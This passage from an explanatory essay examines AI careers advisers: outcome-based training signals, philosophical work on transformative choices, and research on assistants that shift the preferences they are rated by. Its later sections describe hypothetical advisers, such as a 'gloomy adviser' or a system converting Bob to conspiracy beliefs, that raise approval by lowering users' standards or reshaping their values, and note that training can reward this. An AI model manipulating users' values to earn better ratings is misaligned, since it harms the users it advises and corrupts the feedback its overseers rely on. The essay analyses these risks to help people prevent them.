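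To build such a model, developers need many conversations with known outcomes, and those don't exist yet for careers. They could validate it by comparing its predictions for new users with what later happened to them, though the weak forecasts from the Fragile Families data suggest that it would often be wrong. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show that the assistant's replies had helped. If the nurse mentions in her third message that she has saved a year's pay, the prediction will jump, and the assistant will get credit for her savings. A developer would have to vary the replies at random and check that the ones the model scores higher lead to better outcomes.

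The most expensive signal to collect comes from comparing whole conversations, or series of conversations, by how they turned out. Those that end in less regret or greater clarity rank above those that end in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". Nobody has to work out which reply made the difference, and the Bradley–Terry formula can handle these comparisons as easily as comparisons between two replies. But the two replies answer the same person, whereas the two histories belong to people with different savings, marriages and luck, so a better outcome may not be due to better advice.

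That makes the comparisons very noisy. Suppose one adviser raises people's later wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, as in the earlier sample-size example. If wellbeing follows a bell curve and advisers are assigned at random, the person with the better adviser will be better off in only about 51.4% of pairs. A developer would need about 10,000 pairs to be reasonably sure of detecting any difference. If people chose their own advisers, more pairs wouldn't help, because training could reward whatever style of advice wealthy or cheerful people prefer.

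This signal is based on real outcomes, so it needs a separate test less than the other two do, but the developer still has to decide which outcome to record. Anderson and colleagues suggest regret and clarity, but people's regrets depend partly on when they are asked, and someone can feel perfectly clear about a bad decision.

Anderson and colleagues propose combining these signals with separate targets for truthfulness and for the user's control over their own life, and setting explicit limits on faults such as unjustified agreement. In the invented example, a limit on empty reassurance would have removed the ten changes for which the index was misleading. An adviser could still find a way to raise the score that nobody had thought to forbid.

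Only long experiments can detect that, and Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that even a few are worth the cost. A developer could train an adviser on early markers, give a random group of consenting users an adviser trained without them, and ask both groups the same questions after one, two and five years. If the developer keeps those answers out of training, they remain a fair test of the markers. The first comparison would come after a year, when the nurse would just be finishing her course.

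## Choices that change what a person values

Suppose those comparisons worked, and an adviser could tell the nurse at 34 exactly how satisfied she would be after five years of teaching. She would still have to decide whether the standards she would hold as a teacher at 39 should count for more than the ones she holds at 34. Some philosophers think no forecast can remove this difficulty.

### Paul's argument

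The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), which asks readers to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. Vampires are strong, fast and immortal, but they have to drink blood. All your friends have already become vampires and say it's fabulous, but they also say a human can't understand what it's like. So you don't know what you would be choosing, or what you would miss by refusing.

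Smaller choices can have the same gap. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive, can't say whether they prefer it to pineapple. But little depends on that choice, and eating the fruit won't change who they are. Having a first child is Paul's main real-life example because much of the value of being a parent lies in the attachment to one particular child, whom nobody can know beforehand, and that attachment often changes what the parent cares about.

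Spelled out, the argument has six parts:

1. To choose rationally, a person gives each possible outcome a value, weights the values by how likely the outcomes are, and picks the option with the highest total.
2. In a major personal decision, much of an outcome's value depends on what living it would be like.
3. Some outcomes are so unfamiliar that people can learn what they are like only by living them, so nobody can value them in advance.
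4. Some of these outcomes also change what a person values, which leaves it unclear whether to judge them by present standards or later ones.
5. Other people's reports could fill the gap, but the choice would then rest on their values, whereas an authentic choice rests on one's own.
6. So a person can't make such a choice both rationally and authentically.

For the nurse, suppose there is a 70% chance that she would end up in a good school. Then:

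value of retraining = 0.7 × V(good school) + 0.3 × V(bad school)

Records of earlier trainees might supply the probability of 0.7, but the argument is about the two Vs, the values of living each outcome. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value". Better data on schools would improve the probabilities but would not supply the missing values.

Paul also describes a woman who is happy without children and doesn't want any. All her friends tell her that she would rate her life far higher if she became a parent, and all the research supports them. The research is imaginary (the German panel showed no such lasting gain). If the woman aims for the highest later rating, she should have a child, but doing so would replace the person she is now with someone who wants other things.

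### What people can know beforehand

Many philosophers deny that people are so ignorant before such an experience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* summarizes their main arguments. Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Krishnamurthy makes the same point about babysitting and even raising a cat. Sharadin adds that parents typically go short of sleep and money, and many childless people know how that feels. The nurse has similar evidence about teaching, because she has spent twelve years explaining things to frightened people and knows how it feels to be on her feet all day.

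Paul replies that if Harman's earlier experiences were close enough to parenthood, she had already been through the transformation, and having a child would not be transformative for her. This saves the premise but makes it apply to fewer people. An adviser therefore couldn't classify every change of career as transformative, and would have to find out how much this nurse already knows about what teaching is like.

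Kind argues that people struggle to foresee what a life-changing choice will be like because their imagination is weak, which is a matter of degree. Someone who can imagine babysitting can work up from there towards parenthood, and novels or films may help. Arpaly argues that the problem is details that never occur to people. Few have considered, for instance, that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. If Kind and Arpaly are right, an adviser could help a nurse who is considering teaching a good deal by supplying details, such as the parent who emails at midnight or the marking that takes up Sunday evening. The approach works least well for new senses. A person deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant, which would let them hear, has no similar experience to build on. Moving from nursing to teaching is much more like moving from babysitting to parenthood.

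Even so, the nurse won't know everything about teaching before she starts. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, asks why partial knowledge shouldn't be enough. Paul accepts that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, though hardly anyone knows what a mauling is like. The shark case may differ from the nurse's because every plausible value for a mauling is lower than the value of a quiet swim. If the nurse rates staying at 7 and knows only that teaching would fall between 3 and 9, she can't tell which would be better. But that looks like ordinary uncertainty. If she thinks every value in the range is equally likely, teaching averages 6, which she can compare with 7.

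Friedman also argues that Paul's conclusion doesn't follow from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. The theory requires people to act on the beliefs and preferences they have, but not to have formed those preferences by imagining each future in detail. Paul adds that second requirement herself, and her conclusion depends mostly on it. Friedman has some sympathy with it, though. There is something wrong with preferring one ice cream to another when you know only their invented names, and a 6 that mainly reflects ignorance is a poor reason to turn down a career.

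### The mystery box and the right comparison group

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa instead accept that a person may know nothing about what an experience is like. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience, though none of them can describe it. Looking is plainly rational. People can therefore know that an outcome is valuable without knowing what it is like, and other people's experiences can supply the value missing from the formula.

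The box example works because everybody agrees about it. Even chefs disagree about durian, and reports about teaching probably fall somewhere in between. Agreement matters less when the alternative is bad enough. McKinnon argues that people who suffer severe depression before a gender transition can rationally choose to transition without knowing what life afterwards will be like. Similarly, if another year of night shifts would ruin the nurse's health, she could rationally leave the ward without knowing much about teaching.

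Paul replies that people who rely on the box's record aren't choosing based on what the experience will be like, although that is how most people think about having children. Paul also replies that they are relying on other people's values.

Moss raises a more practical problem about choosing a reference class, the group of similar people whose results are used to predict one person's. Suppose half of the women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%, because she may belong to the group whose chance is 10%. People facing a transformative experience often can't tell which trait would put them in a group with worse odds.

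Taken too far, this would rule out learning from anyone. Friedman objects that "maybe I'm different" is a doubt people can raise about any evidence. The doubt deserves attention when there is reason to think that a particular trait matters, and an adviser could look for such traits. But counting only people who share those traits leaves a smaller group, which makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 240 of 400 former nurses are content as teachers. That is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 65%. If only 20 of the 400 match the nurse in age, savings and reason for leaving, and 12 of those are content, the share is still 60%, but the interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

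### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that the nurse ask whether she wants to discover what being a teacher is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would enjoy it. She knows now whether she values discovery, so she can answer with a preference of her own, and the choice is both rational and authentic.

This proposal works better for trying durian than for choosing a career. The nurse's husband would have to live on one salary for a year, and curiosity is a weak reason to ask that of him. It is also a weak reason to have a child, whose interests matter more than what a parent hopes to find out. Paul could answer that this is a moral objection, which would apply equally to choosing out of self-interest. A more serious weakness is that the proposal doesn't help people choose between two unfamiliar lives. Teaching and running a ward would both be discoveries for the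 nurse, and as Callard points out, valuing discovery for its own sake gives no way to value one discovery above another.

Callard prefers to describe such changes as aspiration. People who want to appreciate wine don't yet know what they are trying to taste, but they have a rough idea that there is something worth learning, and they learn it gradually. On this view, a big decision is usually part of a longer process, and a prospective parent may have been preparing for years. The nurse could work towards teaching in the same way, perhaps by training students on her ward, and her reasons for teaching would improve as she went. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly recommends easing into big decisions so that they stay reversible for longer.

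### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Even if the nurse could learn what teaching is like, teaching would still change her values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Richard Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he expects parenthood to change how much he values time with his friends.

One of his invented cases is similar to the nurse's. Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. The conservation job leaves some room to direct her own work, which suits her current values. Police work leaves very little and would frustrate her now, but it would probably teach her to value conformity more. She would then be very slightly better suited to police work than she now is to conservation. Such shifts seem to happen in real life. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, cites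 evidence that emigrants' values move at least some way towards those of their new country.

His solution is to treat a person as a group of selves, past, present and future, and to choose the option with the highest weighted average of their scores. Here is a simplified version for the nurse, with invented scores and no past selves:

| Who is scoring | Staying | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse now | 7 | 4 |
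| The nurse later, scoring the path she took | 6 | 9 |

Let w be the weight of her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − w:

- Staying: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w
- Retraining: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Retraining scores higher than staying if 9 − 5w is greater than 6 + w, which is true when w, the weight on her present self, is below one half. When w is 0.3, retraining scores 7.5 and staying scores 6.3. When w is 0.7, retraining scores 5.5 and staying scores 6.7.

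The method can also allow for doubt about how she will change. Suppose there is only a 60% chance that teaching would change what she values, and that otherwise she would still score retraining 4. Her later self's expected score for retraining is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, and retraining comes out ahead only if her present self's weight is below one quarter.

The arithmetic does not determine w, and the second half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set the weights. If each year of a 30-year career counted equally, the nurse of 34 would have a weight of about 3%, and retraining would win easily. Most people give more weight to the near future, which would raise that figure. A very low weight on the present self is unattractive because it favours whichever path would do most to make her into someone who likes it. This is troubling when a job changes her, and more troubling when the adviser does.

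### Scores from different selves

Adding these scores assumes that a point represents the same amount of value for every self. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, explains that this is doubtful because the numbers decision theorists use for value have no natural zero or unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes. Converting between two people's or two selves' numbers requires two fixed points, each with the same value for both.

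Suppose the nurse had two such points. Losing her house is a 2 on her present scale and a 1 on her later one, and having a healthy family is an 8 now and a 9 later. A later score of s then converts to 2 + 0.75 × (s − 1) on her present scale, so the teacher's 9 becomes an 8. If her scale would stay the same on the ward, retraining scores higher only when her present self's weight is below 0.4, rather than below 0.5 as before.

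According to Villiger, no such fixed points seem to exist. The nurse may care less about the house by 39, in which case it can't serve as one. Pettigrew offers a way to put the different selves' numbers on a common scale, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether this works as an open question, citing research on how disabled people judge their own wellbeing. The same problem arose with patients' ratings, but here it can reverse the recommendation.

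Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future selves as third parties. A weighted sum is a sensible way for a committee to combine its members' wishes, and Pettigrew describes himself in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* as "a corporate entity, a collective". Paul thinks this leaves out what troubles people about such choices. The nurse wants to know whether she could recognise the teacher she might become as herself, and knowing the teacher's preferences, as she might know a stranger's, doesn't tell her that.

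The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit a fortune, and he fears that wealth will change his beliefs. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He would presumably give no weight to what he might value once he is rich.

The nurse's case is milder. In studies cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people regarded moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. A year of teacher training probably leaves both mostly unchanged, so she can reasonably think of the teacher she would become as herself. For an adviser on ordinary career questions, comparing scores is therefore the more serious of the two problems.

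### What an AI adviser adds

In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul (2022) imagine a professor who lets a benevolent AI system choose between two jobs for her. The system compares similar people's ratings of each job on a common scale and picks the job with the highest rating. The choice isn't autonomous because the professor didn't make it herself. She could restore her autonomy by asking for the ratings and deciding on her own, but her choice still wouldn't be authentic in the sense Bloom and Paul use here, because she wouldn't have imagined either life from the inside.

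Paul and Bloom disagree about whether that matters. Paul gives the example of someone who would report a happiness of +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist. As in Harman's cases, the person would be glad afterwards of whichever choice they made. An AI system that picks dentistry because its score is higher may be replacing what the person cares about now instead of satisfying it. Bloom answers that people want a life with happiness, purpose and meaning, and that data can cover all three. He thinks people have all they need if they trust the data and make the final choice themselves.

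Villiger is more sceptical. He assumes an ideal AI system that draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, so his objection would still apply however much the technology improved. He accepts that predictions help with familiar choices, such as which film to watch, but sets out a dilemma for transformative ones. A prediction about the nurse can draw either on other people's values about teaching, which are not hers, or on her own values so far, which aren't about teaching because she has never taught.

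The patient preference predictor, a proposal from medical ethics, seems to offer a solution. It would use the preferences of similar patients to estimate which treatment an unconscious patient would want. A personalised version, proposed in 2024, would also use the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media to reflect what that particular patient wants. If it worked for unconscious patients, it might also help conscious people who are unsure what they want.

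Villiger replies that personal data can't do this by itself. Watching a lot of baby videos, for example, predicts how much someone would value parenthood only if people who watch more of them generally value parenthood more, which is a fact about other people. The personal data only place the person in a narrower reference class. Some patterns come entirely from one life. A man who has always picked vanilla over strawberry will probably do so again, but the nurse has no earlier decisions about becoming a teacher. There might be a looser pattern, such as that she ends up enjoying whatever she writes about warmly, but Villiger sees no reason why that should hold for an experience whose value she can't yet know.

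Predicting her choice instead of her values would be even less useful. If thousands of nurses like her have resigned to teach, an AI system might predict that she will too. But in Paul's view none of them knew what they were choosing, so their behaviour doesn't show which option is better.

An obvious answer is that only accuracy matters. Patients, for example, don't usually object when a prognosis is based on other patients' records. If predictions from similar people disagree with predictions from the nurse's own history, a developer could check which kind better matched the later ratings of nurses who had already made the move. That would settle the conflict in principle, but forecasts of individual lives are still so weak that neither kind may be very useful in practice.

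Villiger replies to this answer by granting, for the sake of argument, that the predictions are accurate and even cover how the person's values will shift. He argues that they still wouldn't show how much weight to give present and later values, because that is a question about what ought to count. In the worked example, an ideal AI system could supply the 6 and the 9 but not w. This is his strongest point, and it doesn't depend on the dilemma. The dilemma is a good reason to be careful about calling a prediction "personalised", but it doesn't make the prediction useless.

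He is more hopeful about choices between two options that differ in kind, where neither is better overall. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy may have to commit to one, and so make helping people or seeking truth a reason of their own. A conversation with a chatbot can prompt such a reason, or contain one that the person recognises and adopts. Accepting the chatbot's verdict wholesale would not count as making a reason one's own. An AI system that learns from behaviour can easily miss these cases, because a person who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just as if they had always preferred it.

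### Talking to a simulated future self

If the nurse can't imagine herself as a teacher, a machine might be able to simulate that future self for her to talk to. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested something like this in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*. They recruited 192 people in the US aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options, most often about education, work or where to live. Participants described their lives and hopes and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged the face by 30 years, cloned the voice, and had a language model write the memories of someone who had taken one of the paths. Participants then talked with this older self for at least seven minutes.

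Some participants met a future self who had taken option A, some met one who had taken option B, and some met both. Another group met both and a third future self, who had taken an option C that the system had generated from the participant's goals. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering might also meet a future self who had become a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought about their decision as they usually would.

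| Future selves met | Change measured | With future selves | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Switched to A | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) |
| B only | Switched to B | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 1 or 2 of 37 |
| A and B | Switched to either | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |
| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) |

The effect of meeting a single future self is uncertain. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference for A amounts to four people. The paper gives two different control figures for B. The results for two and three future selves are clearer, though still small in absolute numbers.

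More switching doesn't mean better decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every future self to show how its path could turn out well, so participants heard only success stories. Straight afterwards, participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked what they did. The simulations didn't reduce people's feelings of conflict about the decision, or increase their sense of control or connection to their future selves, significantly more than the control condition did. Feelings of connection rose in every group, including among people who had only sat and thought.

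Villiger sees no reason why talking to such a simulation should work better than talking to a real person who was once in a similar position, since the simulation is neither the user's future self nor someone who has lived that life. The experiment didn't include that comparison. For the nurse, the alternative would be an hour with a former nurse who now teaches and can mention what went wrong.

The third option may be the most useful idea in the study. To suggest one, an AI system has to learn what the nurse likes about each path, but it doesn't have to predict who she will become. It might suggest a job training student nurses, which would let her teach and work regular hours without leaving the profession. Some of the eight people who chose option C may have been swayed by how warmly an older version of themselves recommended it, so a developer would do better to have the adviser simply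 list the option.

### Forecasts that leave the choice open

An accurate forecast can help without settling the choice, and sometimes it nearly settles it. Suppose the nurse prefers the ward now, and reliable records showed that she would still prefer it whether she spent the next five years teaching or nursing. Her present self and both future selves would rank the two options the same way, so she wouldn't need to weight their preferences or put them on a common scale. The problems Paul and Villiger describe arise when the selves disagree, and a forecast can at least show the nurse whether hers would.

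When they do disagree, an adviser can use the forecast to show her what the decision depends on. With the scores in the worked example, it could tell her that retraining is the better choice only if she cares more about the person she may become than about what she wants today. She may find that easier to judge than whether she should become a teacher.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, warns that a probability, a score or a ranked list can make an open future look settled, and can replace the question of what kind of life someone would be entering with one about their chances of success. Adding a margin of error doesn't fix this, because "70%, give or take 10" still implies that everyone knows what success means. Ji thinks the danger is greatest for people with little money and few trusted advisers, who may have nothing to compare the recommendation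 with and would be hurt most by a mistake.

Ji argues from philosophy and a few cases, and doesn't measure how scores affect the people who see them. The concern is still plausible, because many people in the UK trial said they had followed a chatbot's advice even when the stakes were high. Ji wants AI systems to practise "existential honesty", which means telling people what can't be known from a prediction, which values it is based on and which alternatives it leaves out.

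Telling the nurse "Teaching: 82% match" would fail on all three counts. A more honest adviser would tell her that 12 of the 20 former nurses most like her are content as teachers, that they judge this by what they care about now, and that several say they no longer mind the lower pay. It would then ask whether she would welcome that change in herself.

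## Advice that changes the preferences it is judged by

A former nurse may stop minding her lower pay because teaching has given her something she values more, or because the assistant she talks to every week keeps telling her that money matters less than she thinks. At 39 she would give a researcher the same answer in both cases, so the researcher couldn't tell from it whether her choice to teach or her adviser had changed her.

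An experiment could separate the assistant's effect on people's values from the effect of changing careers. A developer could take nurses who have already started a teaching course and randomly assign them to different versions of the assistant. All of them are making the same career change, so if one group ends up caring less about pay than the others, the assistant caused the difference. Assigning the nurses before they decide would mix the two effects, because one version might persuade more of them to teach, and teaching would then change their values as well.

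A developer who trains an assistant by rewarding it whenever people later endorse its advice rewards good advice, but also any influence that makes people easier to please.

### Two advisers with the same score

Suppose the nurse's rating of the advice is the quality of her working life minus the quality she thinks she can expect, each scored out of 10. The numbers are invented.

| | Working life | What she expects | Verdict |
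|---|---|---|---|
| At 34, before any advice | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| At 39, with a practical adviser | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| At 39, with a gloomy adviser | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The practical adviser helps her find a job at a school with sensible hours and a good head teacher. The gloomy adviser does nothing to improve her working life, but whenever she complains, it tells her that everybody is exhausted and only naive people expect to enjoy their jobs.

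Training would reinforce both advisers equally. It might even favour the gloomy one, because an assistant can change what someone expects just by talking but can't supply a good head teacher. This can happen without any developer wanting it or the assistant planning it, as long as the assistant says things that happen to raise the verdict.

Asking people later can expose flattery, but it doesn't help when advice has lowered their standards, because they still hold those lower standards at the follow-up and rate the outcome more highly. Simulated hindsight, which assumes that preferences are fixed, has the same problem.

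Good advice can also lower expectations. If she had expected to enjoy every lesson, an honest description of a lesson on a wet Friday afternoon might bring her from 7 to 5 and leave her better prepared. The numbers alone don't show which of these happened.

### When the standard itself changes

Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, s stands for the circumstances, a for what the AI system does, and θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change both the circumstances and the state of mind, with probability

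P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the circumstances and state of mind at the next step. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the developer has to decide which score counts.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back into a non-believer.

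| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer. The believer always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

| Whose standard counts | Doing nothing each time | Showing conspiracy theories each time |
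|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that optimizes for the preferences Bob has at each step will convert him, because two steps of enthusiasm outweigh one of disgust. With only two steps in total, it would not convert him, since doing nothing scores 20 points and converting him scores 0. A system that optimizes for the preferences Bob has at the end will convert him even if it has only one step, because that scores 100 points instead of 10.

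Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble the step-by-step objective. Standard training on human comparisons can resemble the one based on the final self, because judges rate an answer after it may have persuaded them. Surveying the nurse at 39 also relies on the final self, but the adviser has had five years to persuade her instead of a few minutes.

### Why no choice of self works everywhere

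Using Bob's initial standard gives the answer most people would want here. But if Bob starts as a believer, a system that follows that standard will keep him a believer, and will convert him back if he loses his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Serving the initial self can also change a person in a way that self never intended. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant serving his original ambition would keep him writing, even though he loses 10 points a step by his new standard. Similarly, an adviser serving what the nurse wanted at 34 might keep encouraging her to teach long after she had come to hate it.

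Carroll and colleagues compare five more objectives:

| Objective | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Please the current self, looking only one step ahead | The system may still choose clickbait, and it can't plan anything that takes time |
| Please the selves the person would have become without the system | The system can't help people develop better preferences than they would have anyway, and may still push Derek into poetry |
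| Please the self of each moment, but leave the course of the person's preferences unchanged | In most of the examples, only doing nothing is allowed |
| Please one self that the developer has chosen as the right one | The developer has to make that choice, and serving the chosen self can still produce a different one |
| Do at least as well as doing nothing by the standard of every possible self | In Bob's case, only doing nothing is allowed |

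The rule against changing the course of preferences doesn't separate the adviser's influence from the effect of living through a choice. Carroll and colleagues count as influence any departure from how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. If accurate information from an adviser leads the nurse to teach, and teaching changes her preferences, that whole change counts as the adviser's influence.

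The last objective in the table is their own proposal. Under it, an adviser could help the nurse sleep better, because she would want that whether she stayed a nurse or became a ward manager or a teacher. The adviser could not encourage her to retrain if any of those possible selves thought the result worse than having no adviser. The rule is therefore safe for uncontroversial help, but the adviser could contribute little to the decision she asked about.

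A second example suggests that a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she always wants them, even for times when she will be tired and object. The scores are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone, but any rule that depends only on the scores and on how each action changes the person must treat the two cases alike.

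Carroll and colleagues accept that this argument depends partly on what their model leaves out, such as why exercise differs from conspiracy theories, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant. The model also cannot directly represent people's preferences about being changed, which is one way Bob and Diana might differ. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they are tiny and assume that the scores are known, so they don't show how often each would fail with real people.

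### Longer training can make influence pay

Training on longer-term results can make manipulation less attractive when users eventually turn against it, as they do with clickbait.

The opposite happens when the influence lowers ratings at first and raises them later. Suppose the gloomy adviser's remarks annoy the nurse, lowering her rating by 3 points in the first year, then raise it by 1 point in every later year as her standards fall. The remarks lower the adviser's total by 3 points after one year, leave it unchanged after four, and raise it by 1 point after five. A developer who extended the follow-up from one year to five would therefore reward the adviser for learning to make them.

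Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case with two states of mind and a change that can't be undone. Suppose the changed person would, on average, be more satisfied in the long run than the unchanged person ever could be. A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will then cause the change if it plans far enough ahead. Long-term feedback is still needed to find out whether a career suits someone, but it doesn't protect them from an adviser that gets good results by changing their preferences.

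### Holding people to their old values

If later preferences are open to influence, a developer might train the adviser only on what the nurse wanted before. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what could happen if many people used assistants that did something like this. Their subject is how a society's values change, but the core of the model has one person and one assistant:

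- change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- change in M = λ(V − M)

V is the person's values, and M is the assistant's picture of those values, learned from the past. E is the set of values that would serve the person best in current conditions. α is how strongly the assistant pulls V towards M, w is how quickly the person learns from their surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates M.

If conditions change at a steady pace, the person ends up behind them by

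lag = (α + λ) / (λw)

measured in steps of the model. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20. Raising α to 0.5 makes it 120, but if α stays at 0.1 and the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag is only 24.

After two years of teaching, the nurse may be ready to care about things other than salary and job security. But an assistant might pull her back toward those concerns by still framing every question around them, because she talked about them constantly at 34.

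She might not notice, because in this model people use an assistant more when its picture matches their current values, whether or not those values suit their lives. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". When they suddenly changed conditions in one simulation, people with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. Sycophancy would make the trap harder to escape by hiding the mismatch that might otherwise put people off.

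The results point in this direction largely because the model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past. The model is more useful for showing that much of the harm comes from slow updates. It also treats fitting in with current conditions as a benefit, although Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim about this and accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary. They write that, in Pettigrew's terms, an assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

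Their remedy is to weaken the pull and speed up the updates when a person's values lag behind conditions. Weakening the pull alone isn't enough, because once the pull returns, the assistant's outdated picture of the person starts to drag them back. But the formula for the remedy includes E, the values that would best suit this nurse's life as a teacher, and nobody can tell an assistant what those are. A developer could have the assistant always update quickly, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that this may make it swing back and forth. If the developer also rewards the assistant for satisfying the nurse's newest preferences, the assistant again has an incentive to shape them.

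### How far conversations shift values

Even an assistant with no reason to persuade anyone can change which values people prioritize, at least briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas. For each, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and filled in a questionnaire on 19 values.

Only the second dilemma involved AI. Some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed set of considerations drawn from the same three models. The models had instructions to support people's thinking without recommending anything, and those instructions named no values.

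Compared with those who had only read, those who had a conversation then gave more weight to their own interests relative to their ties and duties to others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. Most of the difference came from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, it had almost disappeared.

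A shift in values that fades by the next task is probably harmless in most conversations. But Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that the values active during a judgement are the best predictors of the choice a person makes, so if the nurse resigns that evening, the shift could have a permanent result. Participants' opinions of the assistant didn't predict how far their values moved, so a developer couldn't detect the influence by asking users what they thought of the conversation.

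However, the participants were advising strangers and might weigh their own dilemmas differently. The comparison group also read text written by AI, so the experiment measures only what conversation adds to reading. It can't show what AI adds to thinking alone, or whether weekly conversations over five years would add up to a lasting change.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgements. Their judgements were still different two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Training a careers adviser on later approval could reward similar behaviour even if no developer asked for it.

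Lasting influence can also be welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. How long an influence lasts is therefore a poor guide to whether it was acceptable.

### Telling acceptable influence from the rest

A mentor who tries to give someone a new taste is a hard case for any test. Suppose an experienced teacher believes that the nurse would come to love difficult classes, which she now dreads. He brings her in on lively days, praises her when she copes, and waits for her to start enjoying the classes. Many people owe a lifelong interest to a mentor like this. The every-self rule proposed by Carroll and colleagues would probably stop him, because the nurse as she is now wants to avoid these classes.

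Under a rule of informed consent, the mentor could go ahead if he told her his aim and she agreed. But even if she consents to the method, she can't fully know beforehand what it will be like to care about those pupils. The rule also leaves the decision to the present self, and Derek would have consented to becoming a poet. It is still useful against secret plans. A general warning from an AI company would be much weaker, since research cited by Rahman and colleagues found that most people who wrote with a biased AI assistant were unaware of its influence, and that warnings didn't reduce that influence.

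Another test is to show her afterwards exactly how the mentor worked and ask whether she approves of the method, separately from the result. She might love difficult classes and still be angry to learn that he had kept her away on the days when a pupil threw a chair. But the mentor has helped to shape the person who answers, which weakens the test. Bob the believer would probably thank the system for showing him the truth. Asking the nurse both before and after would be a stronger test than asking once, though her two answers may differ.

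A ban on deception would rule out the mentor lying about the bad days, but not influence through emphasis. The gloomy adviser could say only true things, since many people are exhausted by their work. The assistants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues shifted people's priorities without needing to say anything false.

Sharma and colleagues wrote criteria for finding distorted value judgements in real conversations. Under these criteria, a distortion has happened only if the user took on a value from the AI system and later regretted or disowned it because of that influence. Signs include a hesitant "I guess you're right" and a later feeling of having been talked into something. People whose values have genuinely developed tend to push back along the way, feel clearer about the new view, and say "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". The criteria exclude changes of values that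 follow from a corrected fact, and regret only that an action turned out badly.

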